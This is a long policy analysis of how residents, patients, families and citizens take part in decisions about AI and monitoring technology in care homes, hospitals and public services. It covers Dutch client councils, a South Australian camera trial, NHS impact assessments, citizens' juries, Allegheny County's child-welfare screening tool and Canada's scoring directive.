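Under the federal rules in the *State Operations Manual*, a US nursing home must act promptly on grievances and recommendations from a residents' or family group about care and life in the home. The home must be able to show its response and its reasons, but it does not have to carry out every request. Staff may attend the group's meetings only if the group invites them.

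This entitles residents to an answer but doesn't require the home to consult them first. If a home signed a contract for fall-detection cameras in March and the council objected in April, the home would have to explain its decision but could keep the cameras. Washington State's law is slightly better on timing. It covers residents' views on "proposed policy", according to WHCA's *Resident Council Toolkit* (2025).

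The Dutch participation act took effect in July 2020 and requires most providers with more than ten care workers to set up a client council. The act, *Wet medezeggenschap cliënten zorginstellingen 2018* (Wettenbank, 2018), requires a home to ask its council for advice on budgets, mergers and important changes in how it organises care. The home needs the council's consent for general policy on quality, safety and hygiene, for rules that apply to clients, and for the procedure staff use to draw up care plans.

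If the council refuses, the home can go to a committee of three. The home and the council each choose one member, and those two choose the third, though many homes use a national committee instead. The committee can overrule the council only if the refusal is unreasonable or the home has weighty reasons for its decision. Under the old act, the question was whether the home had reasonably departed from the council's advice. Now a reasonable refusal normally stands, even if the home's plan is also reasonable. If the home goes ahead without the council's consent or the committee's permission, the council can have the decision declared void if it objects in writing within a month of finding out.

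The council can also give unsolicited advice. If the home rejects such advice on a subject that requires consent, the council can ask the committee to order the home to follow it, and the committee will do so unless the rejection was reasonable. A Dutch council could use this power to get bedroom cameras switched off at night, years after the home installed them.

### Which devices would need consent

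The Dutch act does not mention any technology, so whether it covers a particular device is a matter of interpretation.

| The home's plan | Council's likely right | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fall-detection cameras in every bedroom | Consent | They change general safety policy, and the home needs rules on who may watch |
| Acoustic monitoring in place of night rounds | Consent, and probably advice | It changes safety policy and the organisation of night care |
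| Companion robots in the activities programme | Consent, if they change general policy on recreation | The act lists recreation for homes where clients stay overnight |
| One robot that helps staff lift residents | Possibly none | Buying equipment need not change general policy |
| A sensor for one resident | None | It belongs to that person's care plan |

The case for consent is probably strongest for acoustic monitoring, in which software listens for unusual sounds and alerts a night nurse. KansPlus' *Enkele uitspraken van de Landelijke Commissie Vertrouwenslieden* (2016) describes a dispute over night care for people with severe physical disabilities. They had always chosen their own bedtime, but the provider wanted to help them to bed at fixed times. The national committee held that this change required the stronger form of advice that the 2018 act later replaced with consent. A home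 that stopped its night rounds after installing acoustic monitoring would also change what residents could expect at night.

A court might read the act more narrowly. Holla (2025) reports a case in which the committee held that a home should have asked the council for advice on its plan to move residents internally. On appeal, the Enterprise Chamber in Amsterdam overturned that decision because the right applied only to moving an entire institution or location. A home could similarly argue that buying cameras for one corridor is not "general policy". As in the French cases, a pilot might then delay the council's involvement until staff had got used to the system.

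### How Dutch councils use their rights

In *Wet en werking*, the official evaluation of the act (Hofman, Kubben and colleagues, 2025), 81% of survey respondents said their council had used its right of consent in the previous four years. A council uses this right when it agrees as well as when it refuses, so the figure doesn't mean that councils often refused. Thirty-eight percent said their council's advice never or rarely changed a decision, and 51% said it did so regularly or more often. The respondents, most of them council members, came from hospitals and general practices as well as care homes. Associations distributed the survey, so it probably reached more active councils than inactive ones.

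Many homes do not have the councils the law requires. Among 669 providers with locations for long-term residents, 43% did not have a council at every location, although the requirement applied to them. More than half of those relied on a central council. The association for small care providers told Hofman and colleagues that some organisations split up to stay below the threshold.

Councils that do exist may be involved too late, and 22% of members disagreed that they received clear information in good time. Some respondents said the home had in effect already decided. A council can take a dispute to the committee, but the home does not have to pay for the council's lawyer there. A German employer, by contrast, pays for the works council's expert on AI. Only eight disputes had reached the Enterprise Chamber on appeal since 2020. That could mean homes and councils usually agree, or that volunteers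 who depend on a home for care would rather not take it to court.

### The camera trial in South Australia

Abuse that a resident's daughter exposed with a hidden camera in 2015 led to the South Australian trial, according to InDaily's *Thousands of false alerts in ‘botched’ aged care CCTV trial* (2022). The state government planned to test cameras in at least five homes. The first supplier withdrew over concerns about its intellectual property, and the trial shrank to two homes while its cost rose from a budgeted $500,000 to at least $785,000, a member of parliament complained (South Australian Hansard, 2022).

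The trial ran from March 2021 to March 2022 at a specialist mental health service, Northgate House, and at an aged-care service in Mount Pleasant (SA Health's *Evaluation of the CCTV Pilot Project*). Cameras and microphones recorded bedrooms and common areas. When the software detected a possible fall, scream or call for help, it sent a message to a monitoring centre, which alerted staff.

Australian Seniors News reported that the health department held information sessions for residents, families, staff and unions, and that people could withdraw their consent at any time. Residents were asked whether to turn on the devices in their own bedrooms. InnovationAus' *‘Botched’ aged care AI camera trial generates 12,000 false alerts* reported consent for 41 of the 57 residents, a figure that combines residents who agreed themselves with those whose guardians agreed for them.

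COTA SA, an organisation of older people, supported the trial because others were pressing for cameras everywhere without a trial. But Slater (2022) wrote on its behalf in *The Use of Surveillance and Monitoring Technology in Aged Care* that "nobody, COTA SA included, has engaged widely with residents" of care homes about cameras. The department consulted the public only after the trial. Over half of those who responded preferred wearable devices, according to Aged Care Guide's *How staff and families differ on CCTV in aged care facilities*.

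The system raised more than 12,000 false alerts, or about 33 a day. If each took three minutes to check, staff would have lost more than an hour and a half of care time a day. Many alerts came from staff crouching. When the supplier added an alert meant to recognise crouching, the software began to flag nurses who knelt on one knee to help a resident. By the end it detected 22% of real incidents, up from 2% at the beginning. Staff could no longer answer every alert, and at least once they ignored an alert for a real fall.

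The consulting firm PwC found no evidence that the system had made care better or worse. The homes switched the cameras off but left them in place, according to South Australian Hansard's *Aged-Care CCTV Trial* (2022). This counts as removal after use on the outcome scale, although the trial always had an end date. The false alerts are the most likely reason the government did not continue the trial. It also had a political reason to judge the trial harshly, since the previous government had run it.

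Residents' objections probably had little to do with it. iTnews' *South Australia's aged care AI trial produced 12,000 false alarms* reported that residents were generally unconcerned by the false alerts and that some found the extra attention comforting. The devices stayed off in 16 bedrooms for lack of individual consent but, as on the English wards, that consent did not cover the decision to buy them.

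### How people with dementia can take part

Some people with dementia have the mental capacity to decide about a camera, under the same kind of test used for psychiatric patients in England. Others can decide with help, known as supported decision-making. Suppose a home wants to put a fall-detection camera above the bed of Piet, who has moderate dementia. A nurse could ask him in the morning, when he is most alert, and show him the device and the picture staff would see. He may not understand the word "monitoring" but still have a definite opinion about a picture of himself in bed.

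The nurse should also ask again on other days. If Piet says no in four conversations out of five, he probably dislikes the idea, even if he remembers none of them. If his answer changes each time, either he has no settled view or the home's explanation is bad.

Someone who cannot give valid consent can still show assent or dissent. Assent is a willingness to go along with something, and dissent is any sign of refusal, such as turning away or hanging a towel over a camera lens. Under the Dutch Care and Coercion Act, which covers people with dementia, supervision that a resident resists counts as involuntary care, and the home must follow a special procedure before using it. Client councils have additional rights in homes covered by the act, according to Officiële bekendmakingen's *De Wmcz 2018 in het kort*.

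Piet can object to a nurse who enters his room, but he may never notice a microphone in the ceiling. The less noticeable a device is, the weaker his silence is as evidence that he accepts it, so staff need to keep pointing it out to him.

A trial gives Piet something concrete to accept or reject. The home could install the camera for two weeks, with a fixed date for taking it down, and keep it only if he seems content with it. Trying a system can also change what people want from its design. *Developing an LLM-based documentation support system with care workers* (Koeszegi, 2026) describes a 15-month project in Austrian nursing homes in which 24 care workers and 19 residents helped design an AI tool that writes care notes from recorded conversations. Forty recordings of real care revealed requirements, including some about privacy and autonomy, that had not emerged at earlier stages. The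 project shows that residents can contribute to a design, but no home was deciding whether to adopt the tool.

Piet could also have written an advance statement before he became ill. This works well if it is specific and he still seems to agree with it. But suppose he wrote "never film me" ten years ago and now feels safer with the camera on. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *Life's Dominion* (1993) that the earlier decision should prevail, because people make such decisions when they can still judge what kind of life they want. Rebecca Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that people with dementia have interests of their own, which a past self should not override. For a camera, Dresser's view seems more persuasive, since the home can take it down if Piet's mood changes. Dworkin's argument gets stronger if the home keeps the recordings, because Piet can no longer judge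 what might happen to them.

### The dispute over Article 12

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities gives disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with others and a right to support in exercising it. Legal capacity means that the law recognises a person's decisions, whatever their mental abilities. In its *General Comment No. 1* (2014), the UN committee that monitors the convention concluded that states must abolish substituted decision-making, in which someone else decides according to the person's supposed best interests. If serious efforts to find out what a person wants have failed, the committee says supporters should act on the "best interpretation" of the person's will and preferences.

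Many states reject this reading. When they ratified the convention, Australia and the Netherlands declared that it allows substituted decisions as a last resort and with safeguards. In South Australia, a substitute decision-maker can approve restrictive practices for someone who lacks capacity (Moore, 2025). Dementia Australia's *Review into Technology and CCTV in aged care South Australia* (2022) cites a warning by Australia's law reform body that surveillance may itself be a restrictive practice. The United States has not ratified the convention. Its nursing-home rules let a court-appointed representative exercise a resident's rights, but the representative must consider the resident's wishes (Code of Federal Regulations, *42 CFR § 483.10*, 2019).

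Freeman and colleagues (2015) object in *Reversing Hard Won Victories in the Name of Human Rights* that the committee's approach could deprive very ill people of care they need. Another objection is that someone who interprets the will of a person who cannot communicate is in fact deciding for them. This is largely true, but the standard the interpreter must follow still matters. If Piet keeps refusing the camera and has fallen twice, a daughter who decides in his best interests may accept it on his behalf. If she has to follow his will and preferences, she should refuse it and look for something he tolerates, such as a pressure mat beside the bed. The two approaches differ most for people like Piet, who can express a wish but might fail a capacity test. For someone in the last stage of dementia, they may lead to much the same decision.

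### How well others can predict a person's wishes

Both approaches sometimes require somebody to work out what a person would have wanted. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies of how accurately people do this. Researchers asked patients which treatments they would want in imagined illnesses, and asked their relatives or other chosen representatives to predict the answers. The predictions were right 68% of the time. They were no more accurate when patients had picked their representative or had discussed their wishes with that person beforehand.

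These studies were about medical treatment, and relatives might do better on everyday matters. But *Understanding Discrepancy in Perceptions of Values* (Reamy et al., 2011), a study of 266 pairs of people with mild to moderate dementia and their family carers, found that carers underestimated how much the person valued things such as autonomy and safety. So a daughter might not realise how much her father minds being watched, or how much he fears falling. A person may still want a relative to decide, even if the relative sometimes gets it wrong, so poor accuracy alone is not a sufficient reason to exclude families.

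Some ethicists have proposed using computers to help predict what patients who can't decide for themselves would want. *Use of a Patient Preference Predictor to Help Make Medical Decisions for Incapacitated Patients* (Rid and Wendler, 2014) suggests surveying many people about their treatment preferences and basing the prediction on the answers of people similar to the patient. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp and colleagues, 2024) proposes training a language model on the person's own writings and other personal data. Such a model might pick up individual views that a survey of similar people would miss. A relative could treat its prediction as one piece of evidence about what the person would want.

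Sharadin (2018) develops the objection, in *Patient Preference Predictors and the Problem of Naked Statistical Evidence*, that statistics about other people are the wrong kind of reason for a decision about a particular person, even if they predict well. A model based on the person's own emails partly avoids this, but the person may not have agreed to that use, and the emails of a healthy 60-year-old may not reveal what the same person wants at 85. The model is also hard to test on the people who need it most, because they can't confirm its answers.

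In the South Australian figures, a program that predicted "yes" for every bedroom would have matched the recorded decision in 41 of 57 cases (72%) but been wrong about all 16 bedrooms without consent. Its score would be higher than the relatives' 68%, though the questions were different. The main purpose of asking is to protect people who don't want a camera, and the program would have missed all of them. A prediction that Piet would have agreed should count for very little when he can still hang a towel over the lens.

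### Relatives, roommates and other residents

Relatives often have good reason to want a camera, since they cannot watch the staff themselves. The hidden camera that led to the South Australian trial showed abuse that the home had not stopped. But a camera also lets a son see who visits his mother. Slater warned that monitoring could cause conflict within families and discourage residents from having sex. She wanted people to be able to refuse without pressure, and thought some refusals would be a sign that the home took consent seriously. If a home reported consent from relatives for all 60 of its residents with dementia, it would be worth checking whether anyone had asked the residents.

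Care homes cannot rely on staff to be neutral in such conflicts. In research summarised by ARIIA's *Technology privacy and safety* (2023), care workers tended to put the benefits of monitoring above older people's privacy. Some also saw cameras as a sign that their employer did not trust them, which might lead them to side with a resident who objected.

Minnesota has a fairly detailed rule for such conflicts, written for monitoring devices that residents or their families want to use in a nursing-home room. A representative can consent for a resident who cannot understand the monitoring, but must first explain it and ask the resident. If the resident objects, in words or by gesture, the representative cannot consent. The resident does not have to prove capacity for the objection to count. The rule will sometimes leave a resident without a camera that would have brought help sooner after a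 fall or caught an abuser.

Roommates must consent too, and can set conditions, such as keeping the camera off while they dress. If a roommate refuses, the home has to offer the person who wants the camera another shared room, if one is available. Some residents will have to choose between the camera and a room they are used to, which is a serious burden for someone with dementia, but the alternative would be to film someone who refused.

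Requiring everyone's consent becomes impractical as the group grows. If each resident had a 72% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, both people in a double room would agree about half the time. Twenty people who share a lounge would all agree about one time in 700. Requiring consent in common areas as well as bedrooms, as Slater wanted, would in practice ban cameras from nearly every lounge. Letting the council decide is more workable there, provided residents who object have another pleasant room to sit in.

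However, the council may not represent the people most affected. Hofman and colleagues found that councils struggled to recruit people with dementia as members and to learn their views. In a home where 40 of 60 residents have dementia, the council might consist of five articulate residents from another wing and two relatives. Those five residents might approve cameras for the dementia wing that they would not accept above their own beds, or refuse a system that would help people there who cannot call for a nurse.

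Under the Dutch act, the council must regularly find out what clients and their representatives want, and the home must help. For cameras, the council could ask for a short trial in the dementia wing and a record of how each resident reacted. An independent advocate could collect this evidence, since the interests of relatives and staff are not quite the same as the residents'. The council would still decide for residents who cannot vote it out, but it would have to explain any decision that went against the wishes they had shown.

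## Patient panels and citizens' juries in health care

Most hospital patients go home within days, so they can't elect a council as care home residents can, and a health service that wants their views on AI has to recruit people. It can draw a group by lot to consider one question, as in a citizens' jury, or keep a standing panel of patients who look at one proposal after another. In 2022 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute that studies data and AI, designed a process for the NHS that combined the two. Patients' findings would have gone directly to a committee that could reject a developer's application. There seems to be no public record of anyone using the process on a real application.

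### The design for the NHS imaging platform

The National Medical Imaging Platform was meant to collect chest X-rays, MRI scans and CT scans from across the NHS. Companies and researchers would apply to use them to train or test AI models. The NHS AI Lab, which the government launched in 2019 to speed up the adoption of AI in health care, was planning the platform. Ada Lovelace Institute's *Algorithmic impact assessment* (2022) proposed that applicants should first assess how their system might affect people, in seven steps:

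1. The developers fill in a questionnaire about the best and worst cases, who might be harmed and how to prevent it. This takes three to five hours.
2. The data access committee screens out applications that are incomplete, unclear or too dangerous.
3. Patients and members of the public discuss the project at a workshop.
4. The developers revise their assessment.
5. The committee grants or refuses access to the images.
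6. The NHS publishes the completed assessment.
7. The developers update it when the project changes substantially.

For the workshops, the AI Lab would pay a panel of 25 to 30 people from groups that such processes often miss. Eight to 12 of them would attend each workshop, so that the same people did not review every project. If six applications arrived in a quarter and ten people discussed each one, each member of a 30-person panel would join two discussions on average.

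Panel members would first have a two-hour introduction to AI and the platform. At the three-hour workshop, the developers would explain their project in plain English for 20 minutes and answer questions for another 20. The panel would then spend up to an hour listing possible effects and 25 minutes grouping and ranking them, while the developers listened. Independent experts would be there to help. If the project were a model for detecting lung cancer on CT scans, for example, a patient with a chronic cough might ask how well it works for people who can't hold their breath in the scanner. The developers could still test that before they finished the model.

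The developers would work the panel's findings into their revised assessment, and an NHS rapporteur would write a separate account, which the panel members would check. The committee would receive both. If they differed significantly, it could send the developers back to revise their assessment or refuse access. This is a good safeguard against participation-washing, because the developers could not play down the patients' concerns without the committee noticing. The panel would also comment on the developers' plans for preventing harm.

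### Limits of the patients' power

The panel could not refuse a project. Only the committee could, by majority vote. It would have at least 11 members, two of them representing patients, who would need four allies to win a vote of all 11. The committee could meet without these two, because its draft rules required a biomedical scientist and a social scientist to be present but neither patient representative. A project leader with grave concerns about a decision could have it referred to an appeals body, but the rules gave the panel no similar right.

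The Ada Lovelace Institute acknowledged some of these weaknesses. It wrote that including only two patient representatives might disempower patients, and that the committee might come under political pressure as part of the NHS. The committee would also have no basis in law, so a change in NHS funding could put its future in doubt.

The committee would decide who could use the images, not whether a system was deployed. A developer it turned away could train the same model on scans from another country and sell it to an English hospital. The institute thought patients should ideally return for a second workshop before deployment, to judge whether the system should go ahead, and again once it was in use, but considered this beyond the scope of its study.

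### What became of the platform

The trial of the assessment was due to start in spring 2022. According to NHS England's *Governing the use of data for AI*, the assessment would form part of the process for accessing image collections such as the National COVID-19 Chest Imaging Database, a forerunner of the platform. The page, last edited in February 2026, gives no results and still describes the assessment as "being trialled", although a notice at the top says the programme is complete.

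The forerunner's instructions for applicants, in NHSX's *National COVID-19 Chest Image Database (NCCID)*, do not mention the assessment. Applicants must submit a form and two signed contracts, which a committee of experts reviews. These instructions may be older than the trial. NHS England's undated page *AI Imaging* describes the platform as a plan, and there seems to be no public announcement that the NHS has opened or cancelled it.

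Budget cuts may partly explain why the patient workshops left no trace. The government cut the AI Lab's budget from £250 million to £139 million, according to Digital Health News' *DHSC slashes investment in NHS AI Lab by £111m*. In *Large-scale system-level digitalisation initiatives in the National Health Service in England*, Cresswell and Williams (2026) evaluated the lab and two other national programmes over 15 years. They found that such programmes started and ended too quickly, that their goals drifted, and that few lessons carried over from earlier programmes to later ones. These findings don't establish what happened to the workshops, but a process that exists only inside a temporary programme is easily lost when the programme ends.

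The AI Lab also paid for a public discussion of who should decide on access to health data. Ipsos' *Understanding how the public feel decisions should be made* describes how the same 47 people attended four online workshops over three weeks. Their views were meant to shape the terms of a research competition on data access, so any influence on decisions about AI tools would have been indirect.

### How a citizens' jury works

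American organisers developed the citizens' jury in the 1970s, and it resembles the "planning cells" that Germany has used since the 1960s. According to *Do consumer voices in health‐care citizens' juries matter?*, a jury usually has 12 to 24 members, who meet for three to five days. They question expert witnesses with different points of view, discuss the evidence with a facilitator's help, and agree on recommendations or vote on them. The organisers then publish a report.

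Organisers usually choose jurors by stratified random selection. For example, they might send 10,000 invitations to random addresses and get 300 replies. A computer then draws 24 of the people who replied at random, subject to quotas for age, sex, education and region. The quotas correct for some of the differences between people who reply and people who don't, but not for differences that nobody measures, such as an interest in technology or a bad experience in hospital.

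A jury of 24 people can only roughly mirror the population. If 2% of people have a certain illness, there is a 62% chance that a randomly selected jury will include none of them. That hardly matters if the jury is discussing whether patients should be told about AI in general, but it matters a lot if the jury is considering a tool for that illness.

### Juries in Australia, Ireland and Britain

Australia's national jury met in March and April 2023. Its 30 members closely matched the population in gender, age, ancestry, education and place of residence, according to the University of Wollongong's *National Australian Citizens’ Jury on Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Healthcare*. They considered in which circumstances, "if any", the health system should use AI to detect or diagnose disease, so they could answer "none". The NHS workshops, by contrast, would have discussed a project's risks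 and how to reduce them.

*How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?* (Carter, Aquino and colleagues, 2024) reports that the jurors welcomed the use of AI in medicine if strong governance was in place. The jurors' main recommendation was a charter for AI in health care, which Pulse+IT's *AI.Care 2023* (2023) describes as protecting the rights of patients and clinicians.

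The jury was part of a publicly funded university research project, so no minister or hospital was waiting for its recommendations. An editorial, *Artificial intelligence in health care*, warned that the jury would be valuable only if somebody carried out its recommendations systematically and kept consulting the public. It also noted that the Australian Medical Association and the New South Wales health department had expressed similar opinions. If Australia adopts a charter, it will therefore be hard to tell how much the jury contributed.

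In Ireland, a jury of 24 people met from September to December 2024. They called AI "a defining opportunity for Ireland" but wanted strong legislation and regulation to make sure the health sector used it ethically, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025). IPPOSI, a platform for patient organisations, scientists and industry, organised the jury and could pass on its recommendations but not put them into effect. Ireland would have had to regulate some medical AI anyway, because the European Union's AI Act had come into force in August 2024.

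Two British juries in 2019 considered a narrower question, whether people would accept a more accurate AI system that could not explain its decisions. Each jury had 18 members, who met for five days and compared three imaginary systems in four situations. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* reports that the jurors preferred accuracy in the two medical situations, diagnosing strokes and matching donated kidneys to patients. For recruitment and criminal justice, they thought explanations were at least as important as accuracy.

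This result was useful because professionals often assume that patients want explanations above all. But the jurors knew exactly how accurate each imaginary system was. A hospital buying a real stroke tool has to rely on tests that may have used different scanners or younger patients, and an explanation may alert a doctor to a mistake. The jurors' preference is therefore a weaker argument for buying an unexplained system than it seems.

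The British juries had the clearest connection to a decision-maker. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law in the UK, helped commission them while preparing guidance on explaining AI decisions. In that guidance, published with the Alan Turing Institute in 2020, the regulator tells organisations to consider a decision's setting and urgency when they choose what to explain. This fits the juries' answer, though the regulator had also consulted companies. The guidance covers all kinds of organisations, and each hospital still decides which stroke tool to buy.

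### Whether deliberation changes people's views

A jury is worth holding only if the jurors end up with better-informed opinions than a survey would have found on the first day. The best figures come from two earlier juries in Manchester, which discussed whether researchers should have access to patient records, not AI. Tully and colleagues (2018) reported in *Investigating the Extent to Which Patients Should Control Access to Patient Records for Research* that 19 of the 34 jurors changed their minds. Seventeen became more willing to share records for public benefit, and two moved towards giving patients more control.

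Such a shift could mean that the jurors had learned how researchers protect the data, that the witnesses were persuasive, or that people tend to adopt the view of the group. Running two juries helps a little with this problem. In Manchester, one jury was noticeably more cautious than the other despite their similar design, so a single jury's verdict depends partly on who serves on it.

There is less evidence about AI in health care. *Citizens' Juries*, a study of older adults' views on smart-home and health technology, surveyed participants before and after each session. But the sessions lasted only about four hours, including lunch, compared with five days for the British juries on explanations. Even a clear change of opinion after an afternoon would be weak evidence of what people would think after they had time to question several experts.

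The quality of a jury also depends on its organisers, who choose the question and the witnesses. *Towards Evidence of Rigour in Empirical Deliberative Democratic Methods* sets out the Australian researchers' framework for judging how rigorous a jury is. The researchers first tried it on their own jury, so the test was not very independent.

### Standing panels and AI note-taking

Many hospitals have a standing group of patients and relatives who comment on services. Massachusetts has required one at every hospital since 2010, and at least half of the group's members must be current or former patients or their relatives. Under the law, these groups advise the hospital, so they could object to an AI tool but not stop it. It is unclear how often hospitals show such a group a particular AI tool before buying it, or whether any hospital lets the group reject the tool.

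AI note-taking software would be an obvious tool to show patient panels and citizens' juries. The software, also called ambient voice technology, listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. Suppose a hospital holds 2,000 consultations a day, the software makes a serious mistake in 1% of its drafts, and doctors catch 90% of those mistakes. Two patients a day would still have a serious mistake in their records.

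A panel of 12 patients could ask how they would find out about such a mistake and get it corrected. They could read the consent notice and say whether a worried person in a waiting room would understand it. Somebody who has hidden an abusive relationship from their family might ask who else can read the transcript. A jury that met for a week to discuss AI in general would probably not raise these questions, because they are specific to this tool in this hospital.

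The NHS is studying ambient voice technology in mental health clinics, other outpatient clinics, and accident and emergency departments. According to *Evaluation of Ambient Voice Technology in the National Health Service in England*, the study will measure productivity, costs and people's experiences, and produce a tool to help hospitals decide whether the technology is worth the money. Hospitals may learn from this whether patients mind being recorded. But each hospital decides what to do with the results, so the study doesn't give patients a say in whether the technology is used.

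A standing panel needs more than a place on the agenda. The NHS imaging design suggests two easy improvements. A hospital could send the panel's own account of its objections, alongside the project team's version, to the people who approve the purchase, and publish both. The panel still couldn't veto the tool, but managers would find it harder to claim that patients had supported it.

### Selection by lot or standing membership

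Selection by lot prevents a hospital from choosing only patients who are friendly to it, and brings in people who would never volunteer for a committee. On a question about values, such as whether a hospital may ever record patients without asking them, a recommendation from such a group carries more weight than one from 12 people the hospital chose.

A citizens' jury takes too much time to use for individual tools. If a hospital considered 12 AI tools a year and called a jury of 24 for four days each time, the jurors would give up 1,152 days in total. A patient panel of 12 that spent half a day on each tool would give up 72 days. The panel could also meet again when the vendor changed the software, by which time a jury would have disbanded.

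With experience, panel members learn which questions staff tend to avoid, but they can also become less like other patients. After three years of meetings, a member may know the project manager well, sympathise with the hospital's budget limits and hesitate to delay a tool that everybody has worked on. The hospital may also stop inviting members who raise difficult questions. Amsterdam's new advisory council avoided long service by barring everyone from the old council, and so lost the people who had questioned Smart Check. Replacing four of 12 members each year would keep some experience while limiting everyone to three years.

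The panel for the imaging platform was a sensible compromise. The AI Lab could have recruited new members for each quarterly round, and they would have examined real projects with the methods of a jury. However, their diversity did not guarantee that they would include patients with the illness a particular model addressed. A hospital could invite two or three patients with that illness to each session, such as stroke survivors for a stroke tool.

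A hospital or health ministry could also have a jury settle general rules, for instance that doctors must offer to turn the recording off, and have a standing panel check each tool against them. The panel could then object to a popular product more easily, because it would be applying rules that neither it nor the hospital had written. This would work much better if the hospital had to fix any tool that broke a rule before using it.

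## Impact assessments in Allegheny County, Canada and the European Union

An algorithmic impact assessment is a structured review of a system's likely effects on people, which the deployer normally completes before using the system. The NHS design for medical images included a patient workshop, but in most assessments the deployer decides whether to consult affected people. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, commissioned an ethics review and outside evaluations of a child-welfare tool and reported six community meetings about it, but the official records do not show that any affected family took part.

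### Allegheny's child-welfare tool

When somebody calls Allegheny County's hotline to report possible child abuse or neglect, staff decide whether to investigate the family. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given them a risk score to help them decide. The tool is a predictive risk model, which applies patterns from past cases to new ones. Most such models use past child-welfare records, and some also use criminal, health or benefits data, according to *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (Stapleton, Lee and colleagues, 2022). Maltreatment is hard to observe, so many models instead predict something that appears in the records. Families that rely on public services appear more often in such data than families that pay for private help, so critics accuse these tools of mistaking poverty for a danger to children.

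Pandey and Saxena quote a 2019 FAQ in which Allegheny County called community engagement "a priority". The county mentioned six meetings about the tool, including three early ones to collect feedback from "key external stakeholders". According to a separate evaluation, these stakeholders were service providers, advocacy groups, foundations, a family court judge and the county's own staff, even though staff are not external. The advocacy groups may have spoken for parents, but in the eight Allegheny documents that Pandey and Saxena examined, families appear only as people whose data the county used.

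People at the meetings discussed whether the tool would collect or share new data about families. The presenters replied that it used only data the county already had. This is a reasonable answer to a question about privacy, but it would not satisfy a mother who objects to the county treating her benefits record as evidence against her.

In their ethics review, Dare and Gambrill found the tool appropriate. They argued that the county should use the most accurate tool available, but that does not settle whether it should spend the money on helping families instead. The published review is dated 2017, and the two outside evaluations are dated 2018 and 2019. The evaluations, and possibly the review, therefore came too late to influence the decision to start.

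### What families told researchers

In 2018, Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues (2019) held workshops in the United States with 83 people, including families involved with child welfare, agency employees and service providers. They reported in *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services* that much of people's discomfort with algorithms came from distrust of the existing system. They suggested more transparency and better communication.

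This research was not independent of the agencies. According to Stapleton and colleagues, Brown's team helped a child-welfare agency develop a model and asked people about particular design choices. Team member Rhema Vaithianathan was also the lead author of the report on how Allegheny's model was developed.

Asking people about a system's design can produce answers that are hard to use. *Affected Community Perspectives on Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Services* (Chouldechova, 2020) describes a scenario in which an agency offers support to young mothers. Participants approved of services such as home visits but were "wholly opposed" to any mention of a statistical tool. An agency could respond by choosing the mothers another way, or by using the tool without mentioning it. The second option would follow the participants' advice literally, but would give them another reason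 to distrust the agency.

Stapleton and colleagues worked without an agency and asked whether such tools should exist at all. They held seven online workshops with 35 people, of whom 14 said they were parents affected by the system. Two were for parents only, so that parents didn't have to speak in front of a caseworker. Most participants opposed current models because they thought the models made existing problems worse. Their suggestions, some of which needed little or no technology, included using data to evaluate agencies and their staff, to tell teachers and doctors when *not* to report a family, and to direct help to families before anything went wrong.

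We can't assume that parents in Allegheny share these views. Most participants lived in New York or California, and the researchers recruited through personal contacts and an organisation for affected parents, which probably attracts people with grievances. The researchers also said they were inspired by abolitionists, who want to replace the child-welfare system rather than improve it. But the researchers surveyed participants before and after the workshops and found no significant change in their opinions, so the workshops probably did not create the opposition.

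In St. Paul, Minnesota, affected parents and teachers organised against an algorithm meant to identify children at risk of entering the juvenile justice system, and blocked it. Stapleton and colleagues, who mention the case briefly, credit the organising rather than an official assessment.

### The county's defence

The county's strongest argument is that hotline staff have to decide what to do about every call, with or without a score. Supporters of predictive models say they are more accurate and consistent than staff working alone or with a checklist. If staff wrongly dismiss a call, a child may stay in danger, and that child cannot come to a community meeting. Stapleton and colleagues excluded people under 18 and recruited few former foster children. A parent who has been through an investigation knows things that the county does not, but the parent's interests may differ from the child's.

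The county's 2024 evaluation covered the tool's accuracy and racial differences in how often staff decided to investigate. Pandey and Saxena also cite an independent 2022 analysis by Cheng and colleagues, which found that the gap between investigation rates for Black and white children would have been 20% if staff had followed the algorithm, but staff reduced it to 9% using their own judgement. This is a good argument against letting the software decide alone, but it doesn't show whether the gap would have been larger or smaller if staff had never seen the scores.

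None of this answers the objection to treating signs of poverty as signs of risk, which is partly about values. Families may be wrong about the tool's accuracy and still have a legitimate claim to be heard about that objection. Allegheny counts as "no change" on the outcome scale because the county went ahead with the tool and no record shows that a family's objection altered it.

### How Canada scores a system

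In Canada, federal departments must complete an impact assessment and publish the final results before they put an automated decision system into production. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies this rule to any tool or statistical model that a department uses to make an administrative decision or a related assessment about a client, but not to systems still in a test environment. The rule took effect in April 2019, and the federal police and the departments for employment, transport and veterans are among those that have completed assessments, according to World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024).

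The current form, described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it. The risk questions are worth up to 169 points. Questions about the effects of the decision, such as how long they last and whether the department can reverse them, are worth up to 52 of these points, and questions about data up to 55. The remaining risk questions concern the project, the system, the algorithm and the type of decision.

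Under the instructions, officials who do not know an answer should choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, because an unknown safeguard earns few or no points, but for questions about risks it makes the system look safer.

The department's score, as a percentage of 169, puts the system at one of four levels.

| Level | Score | Peer review | Final decision |
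|---|---|---|---|
| I: little or no impact | 0–25% | Not required | Software may make it |
| II: moderate impact | 26–50% | At least one expert | Software may make it |
| III: high impact | 51–75% | At least one expert | A person must make it |
| IV: very high impact | 76–100% | More demanding | A person must make it |

At every level, departments must consult their lawyers, test and monitor the results, and give people a way to challenge a decision.

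Safeguards can also lower the risk score. They are worth up to 77 points, including 10 for consultation. A department that earns at least 62 points (80%) can deduct 15% from its risk score.

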